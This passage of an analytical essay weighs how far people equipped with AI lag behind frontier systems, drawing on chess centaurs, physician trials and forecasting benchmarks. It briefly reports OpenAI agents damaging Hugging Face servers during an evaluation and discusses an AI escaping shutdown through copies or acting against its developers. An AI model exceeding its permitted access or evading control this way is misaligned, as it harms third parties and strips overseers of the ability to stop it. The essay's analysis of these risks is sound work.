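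A critic in the same article, Papadatos, objects that Delangue is too optimistic, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This would be true even if both had the same model. A case from October 2026 shows how much this difference in speed can matter. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in its source code before the updates reach users, and anyone who reads a fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 per attack. A victim would only have to click once. The attacker doesn't need a better AI than Mozilla's, because Mozilla has already found the flaw and published the fix, and users are vulnerable only until they get the update.

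### Slow adoption and a rising baseline

That kind of delay is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because they think it is normal and expect AI to spread over decades. They found about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and most still used decades-old statistical methods. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so each organisation may have to learn for itself how to use AI well.

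If they are right, much of the human side lags by years rather than months. A two-year lag at 15 points a year is 30 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. The equipped baseline would still rise, but for many people it would start from a very low level.

People may also fail to use AI tools they already have. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began to switch to thinking automatically. So when people have access to a capability but don't use it, a better product can sometimes end the delay in a day.

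The two camps disagree about how fast people have adopted AI. AI Futures Project cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, a survey in which 62% of programmers used it to help them code, and Microsoft's statement that AI wrote 30% of its code. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such numbers mix serious uses with trivial ones. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but the survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

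These figures all date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the end of 2026. Neither set measures quite what the formula requires. For example, a lawyer who drafts emails with ChatGPT counts as a user, but may be no better prepared than a non-user for an opponent whose AI has read every precedent.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that slow adoption holds back the dangerous AI too, because in their view an AI gets power only when somebody deploys it. An AI that could run a company better than any human does not threaten human managers as long as no company lets it do so. They argue that an organisation won't trust a system with important decisions until it has performed well on less important ones, which gives people time to notice problems and to equip themselves.

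This answer is convincing for most of the economy. Hospitals that are slow to buy AI for their doctors will presumably also be slow to let AI run the wards. The strongest model may be 30 points ahead of what the average hospital uses and still have no power there.

This argument is much less convincing for an attacker. A criminal can use AI against the hospital without persuading it to adopt anything, so the criminal's delay in adopting AI is independent of the hospital's. Narayanan and Kapoor would defend the hospital with email filters, secure browsers, and better ways of finding flaws, all of which can use AI. That is sensible, but the hospital, or the firms that supply its software, can't take decades to adopt these defenses.

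The Hugging Face attack also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. According to METR's investigation, OpenAI's agents did the damage during a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI was still testing them. One could reply that an agent able to reach another company's servers has in effect been deployed, whatever its developer calls it. In that case, deployment can happen by accident, and slow adoption by customers does not protect against it.

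AI Futures Project replies more generally that how soon AI matters depends on the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious ones. Three groups matter most in its scenario. AI companies use their own models immediately, know how to get the most out of them, and face little regulation. Politicians and their staff can consult a chatbot without asking permission. Armed forces are also interested, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. If AI companies reach superintelligence through their own rapid adoption, they could use it to get around other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

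Narayanan and Kapoor exclude the military from their analysis, saying that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is fair for an essay with a limited scope, but it leaves out some of the conflicts in which a gap would be most dangerous.

The reply about early adopters also partly supports the equipped baseline. An AI company's staff are people with no access lag. If they pull far ahead of everyone else, the gap is between two groups of people, which Narayanan and Kapoor also fear and give as a reason for spreading AI widely. For the AI itself to pull ahead of all people, it also has to act against its own developers, or they have to hand over so many decisions that they no longer know what it is doing. The equipped baseline also assumes that the human side's AI does what its users want, even when the opponent is another AI.

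Faster progress is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to accommodate. They say people needn't worry so much about how quickly capabilities develop, because there are so many opportunities to shape how society uses them. But the formula multiplies progress by lag, so the speed of progress matters more when adoption is slow. If the pace doubles, somebody who is four months behind loses another 5 points, and somebody who is two years behind loses another 30. Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that points are not the same as power, but then nearly all their reassurance depends on keeping the AI from acting without permission. In a footnote, they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly, which is the most discussed way progress could speed up.

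### When a lead becomes decisive

A gap is decisive when the human side can't contest the outcome even with everything it can use. No particular number of points makes a gap decisive, and a large lead can be harmless. A gap can be decisive only if the task rewards the extra capability. Nobody can have a decisive lead at noughts and crosses, for example, because any careful player can draw.

The lead also has to last long enough to be used. Suppose the human side needs $L$ months to get an equally strong AI and another $R$ months to put it to work. An attacker who needs $T$ months to win has to finish before then:

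$$T < L + R.$$

A hospital that waits six months for a comparable model and takes six more to install it is exposed for a year. The network attack in AISI's simulation takes a human expert 20 hours, so an AI that can do it has far more time than it needs. But taking over an industry would probably take years, and the other firms would have bought the same AI long before it was finished.

This is why early access for defenders can help so much. If the hospital gets a model six months before attackers do, it is safe from the new attacks that model makes possible as long as it needs less than six months to prepare. If the lag were only four months and the hospital needed longer than that, it would not be ready in time.

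The AI must also be able to turn its lead into power without permission from the people it is competing with. It can guess a password by itself, but it can't run a drug trial that way. The owner of a data centre can also stop it by switching off the machines it runs on, if the owner notices in time and the AI has no copies elsewhere.

Defenders have other advantages that don't depend on having the better model. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that developers can inspect the inside of a suspicious AI, while the AI can't inspect them, and that an attacker has to get past several independent layers of defence. AI Futures Project doubts that such measures would hold against a superintelligence. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough to stop everyone else, but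 securing your computer won't stop Mossad, because it will find another way to get your data.

The joke describes a decisive gap well, but it doesn't specify how far ahead an AI has to be to count as Mossad. We can't learn that from AISI's tests either, because they measured how well an AI attacks simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Finally, the loss has to be hard to reverse. A bank that loses a day of records can restore them from a backup and repair the flaw, so the next attack will meet a better defence. If the attacker also destroys the backups, the bank may not survive. With the Firefox flaws, the same gap could be decisive for some defenders but not others. A user attacked before the update could lose everything on the computer, while Mozilla only had to ship a fix it had already written.

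## Whether people add anything to a stronger AI

People whose AI is a few months behind the strongest AI can still match the strongest one if they add enough themselves. A human–AI team shows augmentation if it does better than the same people alone, and synergy if it also does better than the AI alone. When the AI is much better than the people, augmentation is easy because they can copy some of its answers, but synergy is harder because they have to improve on work that is mostly better than their own.

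Chess has the longest record of such teams, because players went on working with engines after the engines had overtaken them.

### Advanced Chess and the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Both men probably played better than they would have alone. But no computer played by itself, so the match couldn't show whether a player with a computer was stronger than the computer alone.

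The freestyle chess tournaments that began in 2005 could test whether people add anything to a stronger AI, because entrants were free to use any number of people, engines and databases, or to let an engine play alone. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament with three computers, beating teams that included strong grandmasters. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their ratings were 1685 and 1398, while a grandmaster's is usually above 2500.

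Kasparov made the event famous with an account that is reproduced in the blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*. He wrote that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. He thought the amateurs had won because they were better than the grandmasters at directing their computers, and concluded that a good way of working could make up for weaker players and weaker machines.

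That may be true, but one tournament is weak evidence for it. Seven more took place by 2008, and Vasik Rajlich, the author of the engine Rybka, won two of them. A team with the best engine or the fastest hardware can win without its people adding much during the game.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan avoided some of these problems by judging the moves instead of the results. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, as the judge. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but slightly less than their share of the top places for making the smallest errors. So the teams were probably about as good as the best engines or a little better, a much less dramatic result than the one in Kasparov's story.

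### How small the human contribution had become by 2014

Chess players call a human–computer team a centaur. In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, thirty entrants could choose in every round whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, tournament director Nickel (2014) reported the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs had won 24 of their 96 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a lead of 53.5 points to 42.5.

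That is 56% of the points, which corresponds to an advantage of about 40 rating points. With only 96 games, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the result is barely consistent with no advantage. The centaurs also had White in 54 of the games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% with an even split of colours.

The centaurs gained much of this lead against opponents with ordinary hardware. In the 30 games against a private engine on unusually powerful machines, they won four, lost four and drew the other 22. The engines also had some human help, since people had prepared their opening books.

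In one position from the tournament, a person who suspected the right move could have saved the engine most of its search. Erdogan Günes, playing Black as a centaur, had a winning queen check that several engines rated as a draw. He spent three and a half minutes on the move, then trusted the engines and exchanged queens instead. In tests afterwards, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win, and Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes to begin favouring the check. But when somebody entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish rated Black as probably winning within about half a minute.

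Nickel also lists ways people weaken a team. They enter the wrong move, misread an evaluation and lose time operating the software, while an engine on its own can keep calculating during its opponent's turn. These problems stay roughly the same as engines improve, but positions like the one Günes misplayed become rarer.

In 2017 an engine playing alone won a $20,000 freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who concluded that the centaur era had lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. The dates roughly support him on chess, but the evidence after 2008 is too thin to establish a precise end. In a history of the format written for a centaur chess forum, Ozymandias (2019) found only three sponsored tournaments after 2008 worth mentioning.

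### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines, so if people can still add something anywhere in chess, it should be here.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to improve on the engines' recommendations. In one game, a well-known opening book and the engines recommended castling, which led to a drawn endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards instead moved a rook and won a different endgame. The engines couldn't calculate far enough ahead to distinguish the two outcomes, but he had worked out the difference before the game began.

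He says this changed within about two years, when engines began to use neural networks. He won the championship with only two wins, one of them because his opponent made a clerical error. A commenter in the discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* says the other came from an opponent quitting the tournament, so neither win came from better play.

Edwards had tried hard to win a third game, against Sergey Osipov. He planned to make Osipov advance one pawn all the way down the board, and the first part of the plan took 37 moves of manoeuvring. The rest would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, after which the rules allow a draw. He tried something else, but the game was drawn after 119 moves, so the manoeuvre didn't gain him any points. Edwards said that no computer would have considered it. One commenter replied that in that case it was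 probably inferior, and another that the engine couldn't calculate 30 moves ahead.

The next final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) writes that 126 of the 136 games were drawn, and the other ten were wins only because one player, the former champion Dronov, had died. Ten people shared the title. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) writes that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are draws, and describes a trial of a scoring system that distinguishes between better and worse draws.

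These results can't show that people now contribute nothing, because every player in the final was a person with engines. If all of them added the same valuable judgment, they would still draw with one another, particularly if good play by both sides always leads to a draw, as most experts believe. The draws show that extra skill, whether from a person or a machine, no longer wins games between well-equipped players.

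Measuring the human contribution would require games between experienced correspondence players using engines and engines running alone, with equal computing power and several days per move. A commenter in the same discussion suggested 100 players and a limit of two hours of computing per move. No such match seems to have taken place at the top level. We know that people rarely win with these engines, but not how much worse the engines would do without them.

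### When to overrule a better player

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) simulated a centaur, a chess team made up of a human and an AI. It paired Maia, a program trained to imitate strong amateur players, with Leela, an engine that learned chess only by playing itself. When the two recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them.

The researchers first used a version of Leela about as strong as Maia. Against a fixed opponent, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela 35%. They then tried several managers over 1,000 games.

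*Scores of the Maia–Leela team when the two were about equally strong*

| Who chose between the two moves | Team's score |
|---|---|
| A strong chess engine, searching one move deep | 48% |
| The same engine, searching more deeply | About 50% at best |
| A network trained to recognise which partner does better in which positions | 54% |
| An "oracle" that could simulate both partners and the opponent | 80% |

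The strong engine would have scored 94% if it had played the moves itself, yet as a manager it lost to a network that had never learned the rules of chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute the loss to the engine judging each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when two much weaker players would. Choosing which partner to follow was a different skill from playing chess well. This lends some support to Kasparov's view of the two amateurs.

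The researchers then made Leela stronger while Maia stayed the same. Both managers still produced synergy when the difference in strength was modest, but neither did when it was larger. The oracle still scored well above Leela alone, so Maia still had some better moves, but only in a small number of important positions, which the managers couldn't find. The oracle can't be used in a real game because it requires knowing exactly what the opponent will do.

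A little arithmetic explains why a large difference in strength is so damaging. Suppose an AI and a person answer the same questions. On $u$ of them the AI is right and the person is wrong, and on $v$ of them it is the other way round. If the person overrules the AI on a share $q$ of the first group and a share $p$ of the second, then

$$\text{team} = \text{AI} + pv - qu.$$

Consider again the AI that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and the person who gets 40, including 3 that the AI gets wrong. Here $v$ is 3 and $u$ is 53. Even if the person corrects the AI on all 3 of those questions, wrongly overruling it on 3 of the 53 that only the AI gets right cancels the gain. To improve on the AI's score, the person has to know almost perfectly when to overrule it.

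### The meta-analysis of 2024

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments provided 370 comparisons.

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By this measure, teams of people and AI beat people alone by an average of 0.64, a fairly large augmentation effect. But there was no synergy on average, because the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

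The average combines very different results, depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the team beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 69%. We would expect this pattern from the arithmetic of overruling, since people who are better at a task have more of the AI's mistakes to correct and fewer of its correct answers to spoil. They may also be better judges of when to trust themselves.

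The comparison is slightly biased against teams because they are measured against the higher of two noisy averages, which tends to be an overestimate. This bias can hardly explain a shortfall of 0.54.

Most of the experiments asked people to choose between given options, and the teams did worse on these tasks than the better partner alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the teams did better on average. These creative tasks matter most for today's systems, but the meta-analysis has its weakest evidence on them, because they made up only about a tenth of the comparisons and the effect wasn't statistically reliable.

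The study is now dated. Many of its experiments used narrow classifiers that gave a single prediction, which the user could only accept or reject. People can ask a language model to explain its answer, give it more information or have it argue the other side. That should make cooperation easier, though it also makes a wrong answer more persuasive. AI has also overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023, and the study found that teams lost when the AI was better than the person and gained when it was worse.

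### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders gave points for the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against those diagnoses, and the proposed next steps.

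The typical physician scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the physicians who had access to it could have scored about 16 points higher. The trial thus found neither synergy nor reliable augmentation.

Part of the explanation is that the doctors had no training in using GPT-4. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, told The New York Times that only a fraction of them had realised they could paste in the entire case history. Others used the model like a search engine, or kept to their own diagnosis when it disagreed. The researchers, by contrast, had written a careful prompt when they tested GPT-4 alone.

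The test also suited the model. Each case was a written summary, so someone had already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. The scoring rewarded setting out the reasoning in full, which is easy for a language model but takes a hurried doctor considerable effort. GPT-4's score of 92% therefore doesn't show that it could replace the physician at the bedside.

Later trials tested ways to improve how clinicians and AI work together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians work with a version of GPT-4 built for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave physicians about 20 hours of training in using AI before giving them access to GPT-4o.

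*Average scores in three trials of diagnosis, in per cent*

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: no training | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Everett and colleagues: structured workflow | 75 | 82 to 85 | 90 |
| Qazi and colleagues: training | 43 | 71 | About 83 |

The cases and scoring differ, so the rows aren't comparable with one another. Within each of the last two rows, though, the physicians gained a lot from the AI. Both trials therefore found substantial augmentation, and in neither did the physicians with AI beat the AI alone. (In the structured trial, the remaining difference was small enough to be chance.)

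Goh and colleagues found something similar for treatment decisions, rather than diagnosis, in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). The cases had no single right answer and involved weighing risks, costs and what patients wanted. Among the 92 physicians, those using GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. The physicians using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

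The trials suggest that training and better workflows mostly bring physicians closer to the AI's own score. They don't support the idea that a trained doctor and a good model will catch each other's mistakes and so do better than either alone. A hospital could still reasonably be pleased with any of these results, because it may otherwise have only physicians without AI.

### Trusting too much and too little

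People can get closer to a better AI's score by disagreeing with it less, but this is dangerous when the AI is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this risk in a second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They planted errors in the AI's advice on three of the six cases for half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73%, while those who got the advice without planted errors scored 85%. All of the physicians had completed the AI training and could ignore the advice.

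The planted errors were more frequent than the errors a good model makes on its own, so the harm in ordinary use would be smaller than in this trial. But the trial shows that training people to use AI doesn't reliably teach them to catch its mistakes. The physicians in Goh's first trial overruled or ignored too much good advice, while the physicians in this one accepted too much bad advice. Telling people to trust AI more would help the first group and hurt the second.

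People need a way to tell the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice. Sometimes they can check it easily, for example by running a program or looking up a drug interaction. In diagnosis, the obvious check is the doctor's own judgment, but when the AI is usually better than the doctor, the doctor is usually the one who is wrong when they disagree. Checking every case thoroughly would help, but it might take as long as working without the AI.

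People often have information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. The history improved the radiologists' average accuracy, but the predictions didn't, even though they were more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave too much weight to their own reading of the image, and treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though both were based on the same X-ray.

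Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless people could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have them work on it together. They would still be a team in a sense, and the department could outperform either one alone if somebody could tell in advance which cases to give the AI. Shoresh and Loewenstein's network was learning to make that choice.

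People have an advantage over the AI when they know something it doesn't, but the advantage is often temporary. A hospital can give the AI the clinical history too. A remark the patient makes on the way out of the room may never reach the record, but an AI that listens to the consultation would also hear it.

### Agents that work for hours

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to figures from the same report, relayed in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks over the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

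OpenAI later estimated that agents completed 35% of tasks of this length in October. If the two figures can be combined, and if the 35% includes tasks in which somebody helped, agents finished fewer than 18% of these tasks without help. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different periods, and a six-month average probably understates what the newest models can do alone.

The AI isn't the stronger partner on these tasks, so this result doesn't show that people add a great deal to a stronger AI. A skilled researcher would presumably complete most of the tasks, given the four to eight hours, while the agent fails at about two thirds. The result fits the meta-analysis, in which teams did well when the people were better than the AI. The team's advantage over the researcher alone is probably time, since one person can supervise several agents at once.

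A count of interventions is also ambiguous, because a researcher might correct a serious mistake, answer a question about the experiment's purpose, or merely approve a request for more computing power. Some interventions may have been unnecessary or made the result worse. OpenAI could test whether they help by leaving a random sample of tasks alone and comparing the results, as in a medical trial.

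Its evidence for augmentation has a similar weakness. Experiments per researcher rose along with the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and reached a record in August. But the company's computing power also grew substantially, and researchers with more of it would run more experiments even without Codex.

eWeek reports that high-level planning was a small part of the work OpenAI's agents did, and that much of it was coding, evaluation, troubleshooting and monitoring. People were still choosing the research. The figures don't show whether people would choose better than an agent, because OpenAI mostly didn't ask the agents to choose.

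### Whether chess is a guide to other work

Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess to argue that people would remain valuable partners for machines. When the teams stopped winning, Gwern called the argument irresponsible, because engines were obviously going to keep improving. A reader of avturchin's post objected that we can't learn much about everything else people do from a game with limited options and complete information. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have generalised from chess when it suited them.

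He has a point about consistency, but a generalisation isn't sound just because both sides make it. Chess differs from most work in ways that favour the machine. The person and the engine both see the whole board, so the person has no private information. An engine can learn from millions of games against itself. The aim is also fixed, so nobody has to decide whether winning is worth pursuing.

On the other hand, people in chess kept the parts of the job that optimists expect them to keep elsewhere. Edwards planned the game, chose the openings and told the engines what to look at, while the engines did the calculating. OpenAI's researchers now work with agents in a way close to this. In chess, the human contribution helped a little for about a decade and then became very hard to detect. The physician trials point the same way, although diagnosis is much less like a board game. So it seems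 unwise to assume that people will keep adding something through planning and judgment just because these are higher-level tasks.

Whether a human partner helps or hurts could depend on how much time there is to decide. In the discussion about correspondence chess, one commenter noted that trading algorithms can react in less than 10 milliseconds, while a person needs about 250, so a human partner is a handicap there however good their judgment. Another replied that many important decisions, such as whom to hire or how to design a product, don't get much better when made a hundred times faster. Correspondence players have days to think, but that time helps only if their thinking improves the answer.

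Chess is probably a good guide to work in which people give a second opinion based on the same information as the AI, but it is a much worse guide when they know something the AI can't find out or have to decide what they want. A patient who would rather spend the summer at home than have the operation an AI recommended isn't making a worse choice, and none of the diagnostic trials would have given the physician credit for asking about that preference.

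## Forecasting and persuasion as tests

Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like chess, in which people eventually had almost nothing to add to the machine's play. In 2025 they named forecasting and persuasion as two tasks at which they think people will keep up with AI. Researchers can test both in contests, and they ran several in 2026.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

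Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats the original wording, including a parenthesis about the trained humans: "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

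Read literally, the prediction covers trained people working alone without tools. In parentheses, Narayanan and Kapoor add only that they are more confident about teams with tools. An AI that clearly beat trained individuals would therefore be evidence against the prediction as worded, though weaker evidence than an AI that beat a well-equipped team.

They give no date, don't say how large a lead must be to be meaningful, and don't list the simple tools. AI Futures Project mentions two tools that forecasters already had, neither of them a language model: the formulas the forecasting platform Metaculus uses to weight many people's predictions, and Squiggle, a tool for calculating with uncertain quantities.

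A fair test of the prediction would need the following:

- The people are trained, work as a team, and can discuss and revise their answers with simple tools. If they may also use AI, the organisers say so.
- Both sides answer the same questions at about the same time, before anyone knows the outcome. Tests on past events are unreliable because the AI may have come across the answer.
- Neither side can copy the other's forecasts.
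- The questions are about geopolitics, and there are enough of them to detect a small lead.
- In a test of persuasion, people have to do something that is bad for them, and changing their opinion isn't enough.

No contest so far has met all of these conditions.

### Irreducible error and the Brier score

Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people have nearly reached the irreducible error in forecasting, the error that remains however skilled the forecaster, because the outcome is partly random given the available information. If so, trained people already score close to the best possible on the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy.

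For a single event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70%, and scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The expected score is

$$0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21.$$

A rival who says 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.22. In general, if the true chance is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is

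$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. In the example, chance adds 0.21 to each forecaster's error, while the rival's mistake of ten percentage points adds only 0.01. If trained teams are usually within ten points of the true probability, even a perfect AI could score only slightly better.

However, the true chance is relative to what the forecaster knows. Suppose a better poll would show that, of the events that look 70% likely, half are really 90% likely and half are 50% likely. A forecaster with that poll can expect an average score of 0.17, while one without it can't expect a score below 0.21. If only the AI has the poll, people can forecast as well as their information allows and still lose by a wide margin.

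### How many questions a contest needs

A lead of 0.01 is very hard to detect. The perfect forecaster beats the rival by 0.07 when the event happens and loses by 0.13 when it doesn't. Over 50 such questions, the rival would have the better score by luck about 22% of the time, and over 99 questions about 15%.

The expected lead reaches twice its standard error (how far chance typically shifts an average) only after about 340 questions. Organisers who want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result need about 660. They need even more if the questions are related, because ten questions about the same election aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

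Most contests are much smaller than this. They can show that one side is far ahead, but when the two sides score about the same, it's hard to tell whether they are equally good or one is slightly better.

### Superforecasters, teams and AI assistants

Superforecasters are the usual human standard. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

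Teams do better still. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme, in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but those trials are also why Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction mentions teams.

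Researchers have also tested whether an AI assistant makes people better forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people six forecasting questions. Some could consult a language model told to reason like a superforecaster, others could consult one designed to be overconfident, and the control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The first two assistants each improved accuracy by roughly a quarter, so the benefit can't have come only from good advice.

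This is augmentation, in the terms used for the medical trials. The result doesn't show whether a trained team with an assistant would beat the best AI alone, because most participants were not trained forecasters and the models dated from early 2024. Professionals now use AI in much the same way. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional forecaster who helps him improve his own predictions.

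### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. Software generates the "dataset questions" from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems are allowed to search for information, combine several models and use other tools.

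Superforecasters still led on both dataset and market questions after ForecastBench changed its scoring scale in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July they had lost that lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had caught up on dataset questions in May, and that a system from Cassi AI now ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

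"Parity" here means that the difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters was not statistically significant. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters overall, chance alone would produce a result at least this unfavourable to it 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so the evidence that they had caught up was weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the results fit a tie better than an AI lead.

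The human baseline is the median forecast of superforecasters who took part in 2024. They never answered the questions given to newer systems, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how the two would have compared, and it warns that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. However, a commenter on an earlier announcement by the institute complained that the benchmark was unfair to AI because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd.

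Both complaints have some merit. A median cancels out many individual errors, so this baseline is probably stronger than a typical superforecaster. It is probably weaker than a team whose members argue with one another and revise their forecasts, which is the baseline Narayanan and Kapoor are most confident about. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The questions also match the prediction poorly. Good Judgment points out that the example market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records can settle these questions, and neither is about geopolitics.

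A more serious problem is that forecasters can see the market price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it was almost copying them. In a forum post, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten the price. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better once he allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

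A tie on these questions may therefore mean only that both sides stayed close to the market. They would tie if the market were already near the limit of what anyone could know, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, but also if it were mediocre and nobody knew how to improve on it.

Some results suggest that forecasters can beat markets. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market and, based on its own explanations, had relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

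The cut happened, but one event can't show whether the superforecasters knew more or were overconfident. If the true chance was 92%, a forecast of 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.080, slightly worse than the 0.074 for a forecast of 92%, even though it scores better 92% of the time. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be better evidence.

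AI companies have also reported profits from betting against markets. A developer of the AI forecaster Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. With so many people betting, the largest return is likely to be partly luck. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, gained 6% on $100,000 in about three months. Neither figure compares the AI with a trained team.

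### Professional forecasters against bots

FutureEval comes closest to a fair test. In this series of tournaments, Metaculus compares AI bots with its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their record on the platform. The Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, so the human baseline is always current.

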